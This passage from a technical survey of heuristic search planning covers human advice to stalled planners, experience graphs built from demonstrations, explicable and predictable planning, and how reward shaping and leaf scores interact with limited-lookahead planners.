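In the walking task, the robot had to squat under a beam, lift its elbows over two tables, tuck in its arms to get through a doorway, and step onto a high platform. A simpler search first planned the footsteps, and the guided search then looked for a full-body motion that followed them. A cost bound on the guided search therefore applies to the motion and not to the choice of footsteps. In the ladder task, the robot started standing and had to place its hands and feet on given points of the rungs. The baseline heuristic added up the distances of the four limbs from their targets, which contains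 no information about the order in which to move them or the direction from which to approach a rung.

Each time the search stalled, Islam and colleagues saved its state and continued from there twice, once without advice and once with it, which makes the comparison fair. The search made no significant progress without advice, but with it the search left the stagnation region and moved on towards the goal. Over ten trials, the planner needed only a few poses to solve the tasks, and results varied with the quality of the poses.

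Islam and colleagues also tried detecting stagnation from the *expansion delay*, the number of explorations between discovering a state and exploring it. A long delay suggests the search is jumping between unrelated paths. This signal was noisier and led to worse results. They suggest that a region with no way out can still contain many short paths, and that following one of them looks like progress.

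The alternative to asking a person is to design more heuristics in advance. Dornbush, Vijayakumar and colleagues (2018) did this for the same kind of robot in *A Single-Planner Approach to Multi-Modal Humanoid Mobility*, using six heuristics just for climbing steps. One of their walking heuristics adds a penalty for using the ladder, to encourage the robot to take the stairs. This penalty is a preference term in the sense used here. From 231 starting points, the planner found a complete motion to the top platform in 52% of cases and to the middle platform in 59%, with limits of 80 seconds for the rough plan and 180 seconds for the full motion. These success rates can't be compared with those of Islam and colleagues because the tasks differ too much. Islam and colleagues accept that a planner with tailored heuristics can solve the same problems faster and without a person's help, but a designer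 has to write new heuristics for each kind of terrain.

### What the guarantee is worth, and what bad advice costs

Islam and colleagues do not report the values of w₁ and w₂ in their experiments. An illustration in the paper uses an infinite weight, which makes the planner ignore path cost and follow only the heuristics. The bound w₁ × w₂ × C* is then also infinite, so any plan satisfies it. The planner is still complete, because the limit of two explorations per state does not depend on the weights. Completeness applies to the graph that the planner searches, which contains only certain joint movements in fixed steps, so a real robot might have a path that the graph lacks.

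Even finite weights in this field tend to be large. The first PR2 tests used a bound of 50, which would permit a plan that costs fifty times the optimum. As with A*, an overseer can often get a tighter bound after the search. Here, that means dividing the anchor's smallest value by w₁, which gives a lower bound on C*.

The planner can also keep searching after it finds a first plan. *A-MHA\** (Natarajan, Saleem and colleagues, 2025) lowers both weights step by step and reuses the earlier work. On sliding-tile puzzles with 63 tiles, this reduced the proven bound from 25 to 4 on average. In a navigation test, the extra heuristics produced good plans sooner, but the planner took longer to reach the optimal one. Advice that helps the planner find a first plan can therefore delay the proof that no better plan exists.

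In the walking task, 26% of the poses were unhelpful. When the planner detected that the advice queue was stagnating, it discarded the pose and requested another, and it recovered once it received a useful one. Each bad pose wasted search time, probably a few hundred explorations, given that the stagnation test covers the previous 200. It also took the person's time, since posing a robot with this many joints is slow even for experts.

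No theorem limits this waste to a few hundred explorations. In the original algorithm, the planner uses the anchor queue only when another queue fails the test in step 1. A misleading heuristic with low values can pass the test for a long time, so the planner may explore a large part of the graph before it uses the anchor. The improved versions explore one state from the anchor queue in every round, which guarantees the anchor a share of the explorations, but that share shrinks as heuristics are added. Phillips, Narayanan and colleagues point out in *Efficient Search with an Ensemble of Heuristics* that taking turns can be inefficient. With 19 useless heuristics and one anchor, only one exploration in 20 is useful.

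An eligibility test also limits where a misleading heuristic can lead the search. In a grid example from Narayanan and colleagues, the lowest-cost path has a cost of 6 and the bound is 1.5, so plans may cost up to 9. The misleading heuristic favours the corner farthest from any sensible route. Without an eligibility test, the planner can follow it to cells through which the best path costs 14 or even 22. With the test, the planner never follows the heuristic to a state whose g + h exceeds 9.

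### Planning from demonstrations

A person can also give advice before the search by showing the robot a complete motion. In *E-Graphs*, Phillips, Cohen and colleagues (2012) store earlier paths in an *experience graph*, which is tiny compared with the full graph of the planning problem. The paths can come from the planner's own past solutions or from human demonstrations. The heuristic then assigns a lower estimate to travel along a stored path than to travel anywhere else.

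To compute the new heuristic for a state s, the planner considers every chain of states s₀, s₁, … from s to the goal and takes the one with the lowest total. Each link in the chain costs the smaller of two amounts:

min{ε_E × h(sᵢ, sᵢ₊₁), c_E(sᵢ, sᵢ₊₁)}

The first is the original heuristic's estimate for that link, multiplied by a factor ε_E of at least 1. The second is the true cost along stored paths, if they connect the two states. With ε_E = 1, stored paths have no effect, because the original estimate is never higher than the true cost. As ε_E grows, the estimated cost of leaving the stored paths increases.

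Suppose someone has demonstrated the route through B on the small map, and A is not close to that route. With ε_E = 2, the estimate at A doubles from 5 to 10. The estimate at B rises only from 6 to 7, the true cost of the demonstrated step to the goal. A then has f = 14 and B has f = 12, so the planner follows the demonstration and returns the plan of cost 12. It does so whenever ε_E exceeds 1.6.

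The planner runs weighted A* without reopening, with this heuristic multiplied by a further factor ε_w. Phillips and colleagues prove that the plan costs at most ε_w × ε_E times the optimum. This bound holds because a step of cost c can lower the new heuristic by at most ε_E × c, since the chain could always include that step at its inflated cost. Dividing the heuristic by ε_E therefore makes it consistent, and the search is the same as weighted A* with the divided heuristic and a weight of ε_w × ε_E. The bound does not depend on the quality of the stored paths. The planner also adds shortcuts along stored paths but removes no actions, so it remains complete.

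The main test was a warehouse task in which the PR2 moved objects from a pallet to shelves with both arms. The planner built its experience graph by solving 45 practice tasks, then solved five sets of 100 new tasks. Phillips and colleagues set ε_w = 2 and ε_E = 10, which gave a bound of 20, and compared the planner with ordinary weighted A* with a weight of 20. The experience graph made planning 17 to 24 times faster on average in four of the sets and 225 times faster in the fifth. On the hardest tenth of the tasks, the average speed-up was more than 100-fold in every set. About 94% of the steps in the new plans came from stored paths.

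The faster planner produced plans with higher costs. Plans from weighted A* had only 0.60 to 0.64 times the cost, although both planners had the same proven bound. A robot that reuses old paths also repeats their detours. Phillips, Dornbush and colleagues (2013), in *Anytime Incremental Planning with E-Graphs*, reduce the reliance on stored paths as time allows, which brings the cost closer to the optimum. Phillips and Likhachev (2015), in *Speeding up heuristic computation in planning with Experience Graphs*, found that computing the heuristic took up much of the planning time for some common distance estimates. A faster method of computing it cut total planning time by 66% without changing the plans.

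In *Learning to Plan for Constrained Manipulation from Demonstrations* (Phillips, Hwang and colleagues, 2016), a person physically guided the PR2 through opening doors and drawers, and the planner used these demonstrations to open a variety of them. Dornbush and colleagues also used demonstrations, in their case of mounting a ladder. If the robot's feet were slightly out of place, their planner matched only the arms and torso to the demonstration, so it didn't have to correct the feet first.

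Stored paths also affect how well people can predict the robot's movements. *Experience Graphs* (Phillips, 2015) reports that tasks with similar starts and goals led to similar paths. Someone who has watched the robot work, or who gave the demonstration, can therefore expect a similar path on a similar task, even where the objective alone would favor a shorter one.

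## Steering towards plans that people expect

A robot that reuses demonstrated paths becomes easier to anticipate as a by-product. Some planners aim for this directly, acting on a preference that the robot do what an onlooker expects. A plan is more *explicable* the closer it is to those expectations. In *Explicable Planning as Minimizing Distance from Expected Behavior*, Kulkarni, Vadlamudi and colleagues (2016) trained a model on people's ratings to score how explicable a plan is, and used the score as the planner's heuristic.

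### Two models of the same robot

Explicable planning involves two models. The robot's own model contains its actual actions, with their true preconditions, effects and costs. The observer's model of the robot can be wrong about any of these. Kulkarni and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that changes lanes with sharp, calculated moves. These moves may be the best choice given the car's sensors and steering, but a passenger who assumes the car has a human driver's abilities sees them as reckless.

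Kulkarni and colleagues assume that people expect the plan with the lowest cost in the model they ascribe to the robot. On the small map, suppose an observer wrongly believes that the step from A to G costs 9 instead of 6. In the observer's model, the route through A costs 13 and the route through B costs 12, so they expect the robot to go through B. The true costs are still 10 through A and 12 through B.

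The planner can't build plans from the observer's model, because the plan that people expect may be impossible or far too inefficient for the robot. If the observer imagined a door between S and G, no valid plan would match their expectation. The planner therefore builds plans from the robot's model and uses the observer's model only to evaluate them.

### From distances to a score

Kulkarni and colleagues measure how far a robot's plan is from an expected plan in three ways, each on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1:

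- *Action distance* is 1 minus the number of actions that the plans share, divided by the number that occur in either plan.
- *Causal link distance* applies the same formula to links, where a link is an action, a fact it brings about, and the next action, which needs that fact.
- *State sequence distance* compares the two plans' states step by step, again by the share of facts they have in common. Each step by which one plan is longer counts as a full mismatch, and the total is divided by the length of the longer plan.

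If the observer expects several plans, the planner uses the expected plan with the smallest combined distance. On the small map, the route through A shares no actions or links with the expected route through B, so the first two distances are 1. The two routes put the robot in different places after one step and in the same place after two, so the third distance is 0.5.

Action distance ignores the order of actions. In the car study, a lane change is explicable if the car switches on its indicator before moving across, and inexplicable if it moves across first. Both plans contain the same actions, so only the other two distances can distinguish them.

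To learn how much each distance matters to people, the researchers showed participants a set of plans and asked them to mark each action as explicable or not. A plan's rating is the fraction of its actions marked explicable. The researchers tried four regression methods for predicting the rating from the three distances. The best was a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. It accounted for 90% of the variation in ratings in the car study and 75% in a study with a delivery robot. The researchers describe these figures as goodness of fit, so the model's accuracy on new plans may be lower.

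### Reconciliation search

The planner's algorithm, *reconciliation search*, needs the two models, the learned score and a maximum cost. It works as follows:

1. Start with an empty collection of plans and an empty list of explored states. Put the start state on the open list with g = 0 and an infinite score.
2. If the open list is empty, return the collection. Otherwise take the state with the highest score.
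3. If that state is a goal, add its plan to the collection and carry on. Mark the state as explored.
4. Generate each successor and score the partial plan that leads to it, by comparing it with a plan that leads to the same state in the observer's model.
5. If the search has not yet explored the successor, add it to the open list, unless its path cost exceeds the maximum. If the search has already explored it, reopen it only if its new score is higher than the score of the state from step 2. Return to step 2.

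The order of exploration depends only on the score. Cost matters only as a cap, much like the budget in bounded-cost search.

Suppose the learned score is 1 for a perfect match and 0.4 for the complete route through A, the maximum cost is 12, and A comes first in a tie. A and B both start with a score of 1, because the observer would expect a robot heading to A to go straight there.

| State taken | Open list afterwards, with scores | Plan added |
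| --- | --- | --- |
| S | A: 1; B: 1 | |
| A | B: 1; G, through A: 0.4 | |
| B | G, through B: 1; G, through A: 0.4 | |
| G, through B | G, through A: 0.4 | S, B, G at a cost of 12 |
| G, through A | empty | S, A, G at a cost of 10 |

With a maximum cost of 11, the search would reject the arrival through B and return only the route through A.

Kulkarni and colleagues define the ideal plan as the one with the lowest sum of cost and distance from the expected plan, but their search returns a collection of plans instead of minimizing this sum, and someone still has to choose one. If they choose the plan with the highest explicability score, explicability in effect becomes the objective, and the original objective only sets a limit.

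### Why the first plan may not be the most explicable

With an admissible heuristic, A* can stop at the first goal it selects because the f-value of a partial plan never exceeds the cost of any of its completions. Reconciliation search could stop equally early only if every partial plan scored at least as high as all of its completions. The explicability score doesn't meet this condition, because it can rise or fall with each action.

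Kulkarni and colleagues show how a plan's rating can fall, using the example of a car that turns left into a parking space, parks, and then switches on its left indicator. The rating drops from 2/2 to 2/3 because only the first two actions make sense to other drivers. Ratings can also recover. Suppose the first complete plan has three explicable actions out of four, a rating of 0.75, while a partial plan on the open list has one out of two. If six explicable actions complete the partial plan, it ends with seven out of eight, or 0.88, and a planner that stopped at the first complete plan would miss it.

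An optimistic estimate could restore the argument. If e of the first k actions are explicable and the cost cap allows at most m more actions, the final rating cannot exceed (e + m)/(k + m). PPLAN, which ranks plans by a user's formula, scores unfinished plans in this optimistic way. But the upper bound is often too high to rule out any plans, and it applies to the fraction of explicable actions, not to the output of a random forest.

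Reconciliation search instead continues after finding the first plan. Kulkarni and colleagues describe it as generating every valid plan without loops up to the maximum cost. A search that does this will find the plan with the highest learned score, but the number of plans can be enormous. Twenty junctions in a row with two options each give about a million plans. If the search stops early, the best plan it has found may be far from the most explicable one.

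The printed algorithm fails to match that description in two ways. It checks the maximum cost only for unexplored states, so a plan that passes through a reopened state can exceed the cap. It also discards a new path to an explored state unless the last step raises the score. Suppose a robot can reach a hall by a long, familiar route or a short, odd one, and only the short one lets it reach the goal within the cap. The search may explore the hall by the familiar route first, reject every continuation for exceeding the cap, and later discard the short route because its last step does not raise the score. It would then report that no plan exists within the cap, although one does. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati, 2024) prints essentially the same steps.

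An easy fix for the first problem is to apply the cost check to reopened states as well. Every plan in the collection is then within the cap, even if the ratings are worthless, and every plan is valid because the planner uses only the robot's own actions. Fixing the second problem requires keeping different paths to the same state separate, which produces the large number of plans.

### What observers thought, and what it cost

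In the car study, 20 licensed drivers rated 40 plans for 16 driving problems on a simulated road, which gave 159 ratings for training. They also answered eight questions about how such a car should behave, and the researchers built the observer's model from the majority answers. All 20 wanted the car to signal before changing lanes. The researchers left out two questions that divided the drivers, so the model represents a typical driver and not any one passenger.

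Ten people then rated plans for 13 new problems. In all 13, they gave the explicable plan a higher average rating than the lowest-cost plan. The explicable plan cost more in seven problems and the same in the other six. In those six, several plans shared the lowest cost, and a planner that minimized only cost might have returned an inexplicable one. The researchers had set a high maximum cost to let the search reach the most explicable plans, so the study does not show how explicable the plans would be under a low maximum.

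In the second study, a Fetch robot with one arm carried parcels, electronic devices and drinks on a tray. Here an expert wrote the observer's model, and the regression used only 40 ratings as training data. Nine people rated plans for eight new problems. The explicable plans again received higher ratings, but all eight exceeded the minimum plan cost because the robot delivered drinks and devices in separate trips.

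That extra cost may partly reflect an omission in the robot's objective. A cup on the same tray as a laptop can spill, and the observer's model assigned a higher cost to carrying them together. If the robot's objective had included the risk of a spill, separate trips might have had the lowest cost. The raters may have noticed this omission, in which case it would be better to correct the objective.

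### Limiting the price of explicability

Other planners add a weighted explicability term to the cost. Hanni, Boateng and Zhang (2024), in *Safe Explicable Planning*, object that the two quantities have different scales, so no choice of weight limits how much worse the plan can be for the robot's own objective. In one of their examples, a person expects a robot to put a box down close by, next to a cup. The person may not see whether the cup contains water. If it does, knocking it over could cause an electric shock.

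Hanni and colleagues work with actions whose results are uncertain, so the planner looks for a *policy*, a rule that gives an action for every state. They maximize the policy's expected reward in the observer's model, provided that, from every state, its expected reward in the robot's model is at least δ times the best possible. Like the cost caps on preference terms, this limit holds no matter how mistaken the observer is.

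Hanni and colleagues' exact method starts from the robot's best policy and changes one action at a time, without ever raising the expected reward in the robot's model. It abandons a branch once the reward falls below the limit. They prove that such a path leads to every permitted policy that no other permitted policy beats in the observer's model. All the policies along the path are within the limit, so the method never cuts it off and returns every one of these unbeaten policies.

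This guarantee takes a lot of computation. One test used a 4 × 5 grid beside a cliff. The robot could walk safely along the edge, but the observer thought it might slip. With δ = 0.9, the exact method examined about 149,000 policies in 90 minutes and kept three, all of which steered the robot away from the edge for part of the way. A greedy version that returns only one such policy examined 19 in under a second.

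In a test with a real robot that fetched a napkin, the limit changed how the robot met the person's expectation. The person expected the napkin next to the plate, but the lowest-cost behaviour was to leave it beside a vase, away from the person. With δ = 0.85, the robot drove round to the person's side of the table and put the napkin by the plate. With δ = 0.8, it first moved the vase out of the way.

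Hanni, Montaño and Zhang (2025), in *Safe Explicable Policy Search*, extend the approach to robots that learn by trial and error, with limits on task reward and safety risk that hold on average but not in every run. They tested it in simulation and on a robot arm, but assumed what users would expect instead of measuring it.

### Predicting how someone will play

Game designers want to know how different kinds of player will get through a level, and the shortest solution often doesn't show this. *RPGPref* (Lang and Young, 2022) presents a heuristic that leads a planner to the solution a given kind of player would choose. The designer describes a playstyle by assigning numbers to actions and facts, with higher numbers for those the player likes.

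RPGPref uses the same simplified task as the FF planner, in which actions never remove facts. To evaluate a state, it does the following:

1. It builds up the simplified task in layers until no new actions become available.
2. It gives each action the average of three numbers: the player's liking for the action, their average liking for its effects, and the average value passed on by the actions that made it possible. A fact takes the value of the best action that produces it.
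3. It works backwards from the goal and picks the highest-valued action that produces each fact it needs.
4. It returns the number of actions picked.

Lang and Young's example has two rooms, and the goal is to turn on the lights. In room 1 the player only has to flip a switch, while in room 2 the player has to pick up a key and use it. FF's heuristic gives room 1 a value of 1 and room 2 a value of 2, so the planner enters room 1. If the player likes using the key, RPGPref raises room 1's value to 3, which counts walking to room 2, picking up the key and using it. Room 2 keeps its value of 2, so the planner enters room 2, and the plan takes three steps instead of two.

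The preference adds 2 to the estimate for room 1, where the true remaining cost is 1. This addition depends on the length of the detour and hardly at all on the strength of the preference. Any value that makes the key more attractive than the switch adds the same amount, so a mild preference can lead to a long detour. Capping the player's numbers would therefore not limit the plan's cost. Lang and Young also say that heuristic planners typically search depth-first without backtracking, and such a planner can get stuck in a dead end.

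The study tested whether people could recognize the playstyles. In the first part, ten participants rated how likely a "fighter" and a "tactician" would be to take each action in a science-fiction level and a western level. A fighter takes the most direct approach and ignores risk, while a tactician plans carefully and avoids it. The planner used the average ratings as preference values and produced one playthrough for each playstyle in each level. In the science-fiction level, the fighter shot the guards at the front gate and destroyed the gun turrets. The tactician sneaked in through the loading bay, hacked the turrets and blew up the base by remote control.

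In the second part, 22 participants rated on a six-point scale how well each playthrough matched each playstyle. They rated all four playthroughs as matching the intended style (p < 0.0001), and as matching it better than the other style (p of about 0.0002 or less). Six people participated in both parts, but the results remained significant without them.

But recognizing a style is easier than predicting a player. The participants read whole playthroughs with descriptions of both styles in front of them, and the styles were chosen to be easy to tell apart. Nobody compared the plans with how real fighters or tacticians played. Lang and Young also point out that their simulated player knows the whole level, while a real player who faces two closed doors may choose at random.

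### Predictable to whom?

*Plan predictability*, as defined at the start, concerns someone who knows the objective but not the heuristic. Explicable planning is for someone who may be wrong about the robot's costs and abilities. Plans can become more predictable to one of these people while becoming less predictable to the other.

The small map shows this, using the formula for observers who expect low-cost plans, with β = 1. If the planner switches from the route through A to the route through B to satisfy the observer who thinks that the step from A to G has a cost of 9, the probability that this observer foresees its plan rises from 0.27 to 0.73. For an overseer who knows the objective, that probability falls from 0.88 to 0.12.

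RPGPref has a similar effect. Someone who knows that the player likes keys can foresee the visit to room 2, but someone who knows only that shorter plans are better would expect the player to flip the switch. An overseer could predict the plans somewhat better by learning the playstyle or, for reconciliation search, the observer's model and the learned score. But a random forest trained on other people's ratings is hard to work through by hand, so in practice the overseer would probably have to run the planner.

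An explicable plan is hard to predict, even for the intended observer, if other plans fit the observer's expectations equally well. Sreedharan and colleagues therefore score a partly executed plan as more predictable the fewer ways the observer thinks it could continue. By this measure, a plan can also be predictable without being explicable. For example, a robot whose first move leaves it only one way to the goal is easy to predict from then on, even if that move made no sense to the observer.

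A robot that aims only to be predictable may never finish its task. Lepers, Thomas and colleagues (2024), in *How to Exhibit More Predictable Behaviors*, look for the policy that minimizes an observer's expected number of wrong guesses. In one of their examples, the robot can either stay where it is or try to reach the goal, and each try succeeds one time in ten. The observer expects the robot to keep trying but always predicts that it won't move, because that is the most likely result of each try. The observer is then wrong once if the robot keeps trying until it succeeds, but never wrong if the robot doesn't try, so the most predictable policy never reaches the goal.

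Lepers and colleagues prove that this cannot happen if the observer predicts actions instead of positions, provided the task is well posed. The observer would then be wrong every time the robot failed to try. Penalizing the robot for each step also solves the problem, because staying put forever would incur an infinite total penalty.

*Legibility*, which means revealing the goal early, can also conflict with predictability. *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025) gives the example of an arm that reaches for one of two neighbouring objects. A straight path is the shortest and the easiest to predict for someone who knows the target, but other observers can't tell early on which object the arm is reaching for. A path that curves away early is longer but makes the target clear sooner.

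In *The Mirror Agent Model*, Persiani and Hellström (2026) measured how making a simulated agent more legible affected its performance. The agent walks through tunnels with obstacles and patches of different colours, and each version of it prefers one colour. They left its reward unchanged but added a term to the estimates it uses to choose actions, so that it favoured actions that would reveal its preferred colour to an observer. As they raised the weight of this term from 0 to 5, the legibility score rose from 0.30 to 0.51, and the share of tunnels completed without hitting an obstacle fell from 99% to 87%.

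All these methods depend on a good model of the observer. *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (2026) argues that a planner must evaluate its plans from the perspective of someone whose model of it may be inaccurate. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) notes that research on predictability often assumes that the robot and the observer share the same costs. Under that assumption, an overseer who knows the objective and a bystander would expect the same plan. The paper proposes estimating people's expectations from their demonstrations and from the corrections they make while the robot acts. It recommends testing the estimates in new situations by asking people how predictable the robot seems and by recording how often they anticipate its actions correctly and how often they step in. Both kinds of measurement are needed because people's sense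 of how predictable a robot is does not always match how well they predict it, as Lepers and colleagues note from earlier research on social robots.

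## Planners with limited lookahead: the heuristic acts as an objective

All the planners so far search until they have a complete plan. A robot that has to react within a fraction of a second often can't do that. Instead, it looks a few steps ahead, adds up the costs of those steps, and uses its heuristic to score the last state on each path. This last state is called a *leaf*, and its heuristic value is the *leaf score*. The robot then takes the first action of the best path and starts again from the new state.

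A planner with limited lookahead chooses between unfinished plans, using the heuristic in place of the cost it hasn't worked out for each one. A preference in the heuristic therefore counts as if it were a real cost.

### One step of lookahead on the small map

Suppose the designer sets p(A) = 2.5, so h′(A) = 7.5. A planner that looks one step ahead compares 4 + 7.5 = 11.5 for A with 5 + 6 = 11 for B, so it moves to B. The only step from B to the goal adds 7, for a total of 12.

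With the same numbers, A* also starts by exploring S and then B, which puts the goal on the open list with f = 12. But A is still on the list with f = 11.5, so A* explores A next, finds the goal at a cost of 10 and returns that plan.

The one-step planner's losses also accumulate. Suppose ten copies of the small map are joined end to end, with p = 2.5 at every A, and the heuristic is exact for all the copies still ahead. The one-step planner goes through B in every copy, for a total cost of 120. For A*, the excess cost is at most the overestimate at a single state, which is 1.5 here. The cheapest plan costs 100 and the next cheapest costs 102, so A* returns the cheapest plan.

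### Rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

Work on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns a policy by trial and error, explains the difference. The objective there is usually to maximize reward instead of minimizing cost, and a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is at most 1. When rewards are rare, designers often add extra ones to guide the learner. This is called *reward shaping*, and it can easily change which policy is best. For example, a robot that earned a point every time it entered a room someone likes might go in and out of the room forever.

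Ng, Harada and Russell showed in 1999 how to avoid this. The designer chooses a function L that gives each state a number, its *potential*, and adds the discounted change in potential to the reward for each step from s to s′:

new reward = original reward + γL(s′) − L(s)

With γ = 1, the robot gains the room's potential when it enters and loses it when it leaves, so a round trip earns nothing extra. In general, over the first T steps, the intermediate potentials cancel and the additions sum to γᵀL(s_T) − L(s₀). If γ is below 1 and L is bounded, the first term shrinks to zero as T grows, leaving −L(s₀). All policies start from the same state, so their totals change by the same amount and their ranking doesn't change.

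*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) reviews this theorem and its later extensions. The theorem's converse also holds. Apart from rescaling the reward, potential-based shaping is the only per-step addition to the reward that is safe for every task. The potential may change during learning, for example because a person's preferences change, as long as each step subtracts the potential s had when the agent left it and adds the potential s′ had when the agent reached it.

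If a task ends, the final potential must not depend on what the agent did, and the usual way to ensure this is to set it to zero in every final state. A* has a similar requirement. It returned the plan of cost 12 when a bonus applied to arriving through B but not through A.

A planning heuristic h can serve as a potential L = −h, since states near the goal should have high values. *Reinforcement Learning for Classical Planning* (2021) does this with standard heuristics, including FF's. It points out that even the exact heuristic h* needs correcting when γ is below 1, because h* adds up undiscounted costs. With γ = 0.99, a hundred steps of cost 1 have a discounted total of 63.4.

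Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* proves that, for several learning algorithms, a learner that starts with the potentials as its value estimates makes the same updates as one that starts at zero and receives the shaped reward. A preference in the potential therefore acts as an initial estimate that enough experience can correct.

### A leaf score is a shaped reward

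Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2011), in *Optimal Rewards versus Leaf-Evaluation Heuristics in Planning Agents*, apply the same cancellation to a planner that looks H steps ahead. Consider a path s₀, s₁, …, s_H with rewards r₀, …, r_{H−1}. A planner that uses L as its leaf score gives the path a value of

r₀ + γr₁ + … + γᴴ⁻¹r_{H−1} + γᴴL(s_H)

Suppose instead that the planner has no leaf score but receives the shaped reward at every step. At step t, shaping adds γᵗ⁺¹L(s_{t+1}) − γᵗL(s_t) to the discounted total. The terms between the start and the leaf cancel, so the additions sum to γᴴL(s_H) − L(s₀). The two planners' values for a path therefore differ only by L(s₀), which is the same for every path from the current state, so both planners rank the paths identically.

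By this lemma, a planner with limited lookahead maximizes the original reward plus the discounted leaf score, γᴴL(s_H), so the preference can affect the ranking. With unlimited lookahead, that term vanishes and the preference has no effect.

If L(s) were the true value of every state s, a planner that searched all paths of length H would lose nothing by stopping there, because L would account exactly for the rest of the plan. But a preference that conflicts with the objective moves L away from the true values.

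Sorg and colleagues add that planners that only approximate these totals may behave differently under the two schemes, even though both rank paths the same way. The planners in their experiments do not.

### A* as Dijkstra's algorithm on adjusted costs

A* has the same structure. Dijkstra's algorithm, which is older, explores states in order of g alone. Suppose the designer replaces the cost c of each step from s to s′ with

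c + h(s′) − h(s)

and runs Dijkstra's algorithm on these adjusted costs. Along a path from the start to n, the intermediate heuristic values cancel and the total is g(n) + h(n) − h(start), or f(n) minus a constant. The algorithm therefore explores states in the same order as A*. The adjusted cost is non-negative exactly when h(s) ≤ c + h(s′), which is the condition for consistency.

Dijkstra's algorithm needs non-negative costs to guarantee that it has found the cheapest path to a state by the time it explores that state. Goldberg and Harrelson, in *Computing the Shortest Path*, use heuristics that meet this condition by design. They compute the estimates from stored distances to a few landmarks, and by the triangle inequality, an estimate can't fall by more than the cost of a step. On road networks, their best algorithm is much faster than A* with straight-line distances.

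The table shows the adjusted costs on the small map.

| Step or route | Original cost | Adjusted with h | Adjusted with p(A) = 2.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| S to A | 4 | 0 | 2.5 |
| A to G | 6 | 1 | −1.5 |
| S to B | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| B to G | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Whole route through A | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Whole route through B | 12 | 3 | 3 |

The preference adds 2.5 when the robot enters A and subtracts 2.5 when it leaves, so neither route's total changes. The one-step planner compares 2.5 with 2, which includes the addition but not the subtraction.

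A* can also stop before it counts the refund. With p(A) = 4, the step to A has an adjusted cost of 4, while the whole route through B has a total of 3. A* therefore selects the goal before it explores A, although the route through A still has a total of 1. If A* searched until the open list was empty and returned the cheapest plan found, no finite preference could change the cost of that plan on a finite map. The separation between heuristic and objective holds when the search runs to completion, but it can fail when the search stops earlier.

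### What a leaf score cannot express

Leaf scores can influence a planner only through the state where each path ends. Sorg and colleagues prove that general rewards can express more, using two two-step paths from s₁ to s₃. One path passes through s₂ and the other through s₄, and the original reward is zero throughout. Shaping with any potential L gives both paths a total of −L(s₁) + γ²L(s₃), so the planner ranks them equally. A general reward can be higher for passing through s₂ than for passing through s₄.

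On the small map, a preference for B in the leaf score therefore has no effect on a planner with two steps of lookahead. Both routes end at G, so the planner takes the lower-cost one through A. A designer who wants such a planner to use B has to change the cost of a step, which also changes the objective.

Sorg and colleagues compared the two approaches in a 5 × 5 maze with eight pits. The agent earned a reward of 1 for each visit to the goal and went back to the start whenever it reached the goal or fell into a pit. A learning algorithm tuned either a leaf score or a general reward to make the agent reach the goal as often as possible.

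In one test, a fifth of all moves failed, and the planner sampled only two outcomes of each action. The tuned general rewards beat the leaf scores at every depth. Deeper lookahead helped planners that used only the original reward, but it hurt those with a leaf score. Even when the leaf score was the true value of each state, looking one step ahead worked better than looking three steps ahead. Each extra level of search added sampling errors, which a leaf score can't correct.

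The second test used *UCT*, a popular method that samples complete paths, trying promising actions more often but giving a bonus to rarely tried ones. When moves never failed and planners sampled 100 paths per decision, those with tuned leaf scores did better looking 5 steps ahead than looking 15 steps ahead. Planners with tuned general rewards came close to the best possible behaviour at every depth.

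Sorg (2011), in *The Optimal Reward Problem*, repeated the comparison in the board game Othello, again with UCT and 100 sampled paths. The general rewards performed clearly better when the planner looked 16 moves ahead. At 2 moves they had no advantage, perhaps because little error can arise over such short paths. At 32 moves, the best general reward and the best leaf score were statistically indistinguishable, and Sorg suspects that 100 samples were too few for paths of that length.

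These experiments show that a leaf score's influence depends on the search depth and number of samples as well as on the score itself. An overseer who approved a leaf score at one depth would therefore need to test it again at another. The experiments do not show how much a conflicting preference would reduce performance on the designer's objective, because both kinds of guidance were tuned to serve that objective.

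### A test of shaping in planning

The theorem of Ng, Harada and Russell is about the best policy, which a learner with limited training may never find. In *Understanding Reward Shaping in Planning*, Shuhailo, Ghaffari and colleagues (2026) tested nine reward designs on nine domains from a 2023 planning competition. They trained neural networks with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and varied only the reward. Each attempt at a problem was limited to 30 seconds.

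One design used a *terminal reward*, given only at the end of an attempt and based on the number of goal facts achieved. Another added potential-based shaping from a planning heuristic to this reward.

| Problems solved (%) | Terminal reward | With shaping from a heuristic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average over nine domains | 40.4 ± 0.4 | 41.6 ± 0.6 |
| Blocks | 62.9 ± 5.4 | 70.2 ± 5.3 |
| Rovers | 56.4 ± 1.4 | 60.7 ± 1.2 |
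| Ferry | 7.4 ± 1.9 | 5.5 ± 0.8 |

Shaping had the highest average of the nine designs, but its lead over the terminal reward was small. Most of that lead came from Blocks, where results varied a lot between the three runs. Without Blocks, the lead would be about 0.5 percentage points.

Shaping also often led to much longer plans. In Rovers, where it solved the most problems, it produced the longest plans of any design. This is consistent with the theorem, because without discounting, the terminal reward is the same for a long plan as for a short one that achieves the same goals. Shaping adds the same total to every plan that reaches the goal, so it doesn't favor shorter plans either.

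Shuhailo and colleagues trained and scored the networks on the same problems, so the study can show how these rewards affect PPO on those problems but not on new ones. The researchers warn against drawing general conclusions about reinforcement learning or planning. The heuristic estimated progress towards the goal and did not represent anyone's preferences. The results are still a reason not to assume that rewards with the same best policy will produce the same behaviour.

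Bahrpeyma cites another example from deep reinforcement learning. Müller and Kudenko found in 2025 that adding a constant to every potential measurably changed how well shaping worked, although in theory it should make no difference.

### Does more computation restore the guarantee?

The trouble comes from stopping the search early, so giving the planner more computing power could help, depending on how it uses the extra power.

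More samples at the same depth don't remove the preference. With suitable settings, UCT's estimates converge to the values that an exhaustive search of the same depth would compute, and those values include the leaf scores. More sampling therefore makes the planner follow the combination of objective and preference more accurately.

Deeper lookahead does help if the planner discounts future rewards. *Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning* (2020) proves a limit on how much total reward a planner can lose by looking only H steps ahead. If the planner's model of the world is exact and it finds the best H-step path, the limit is

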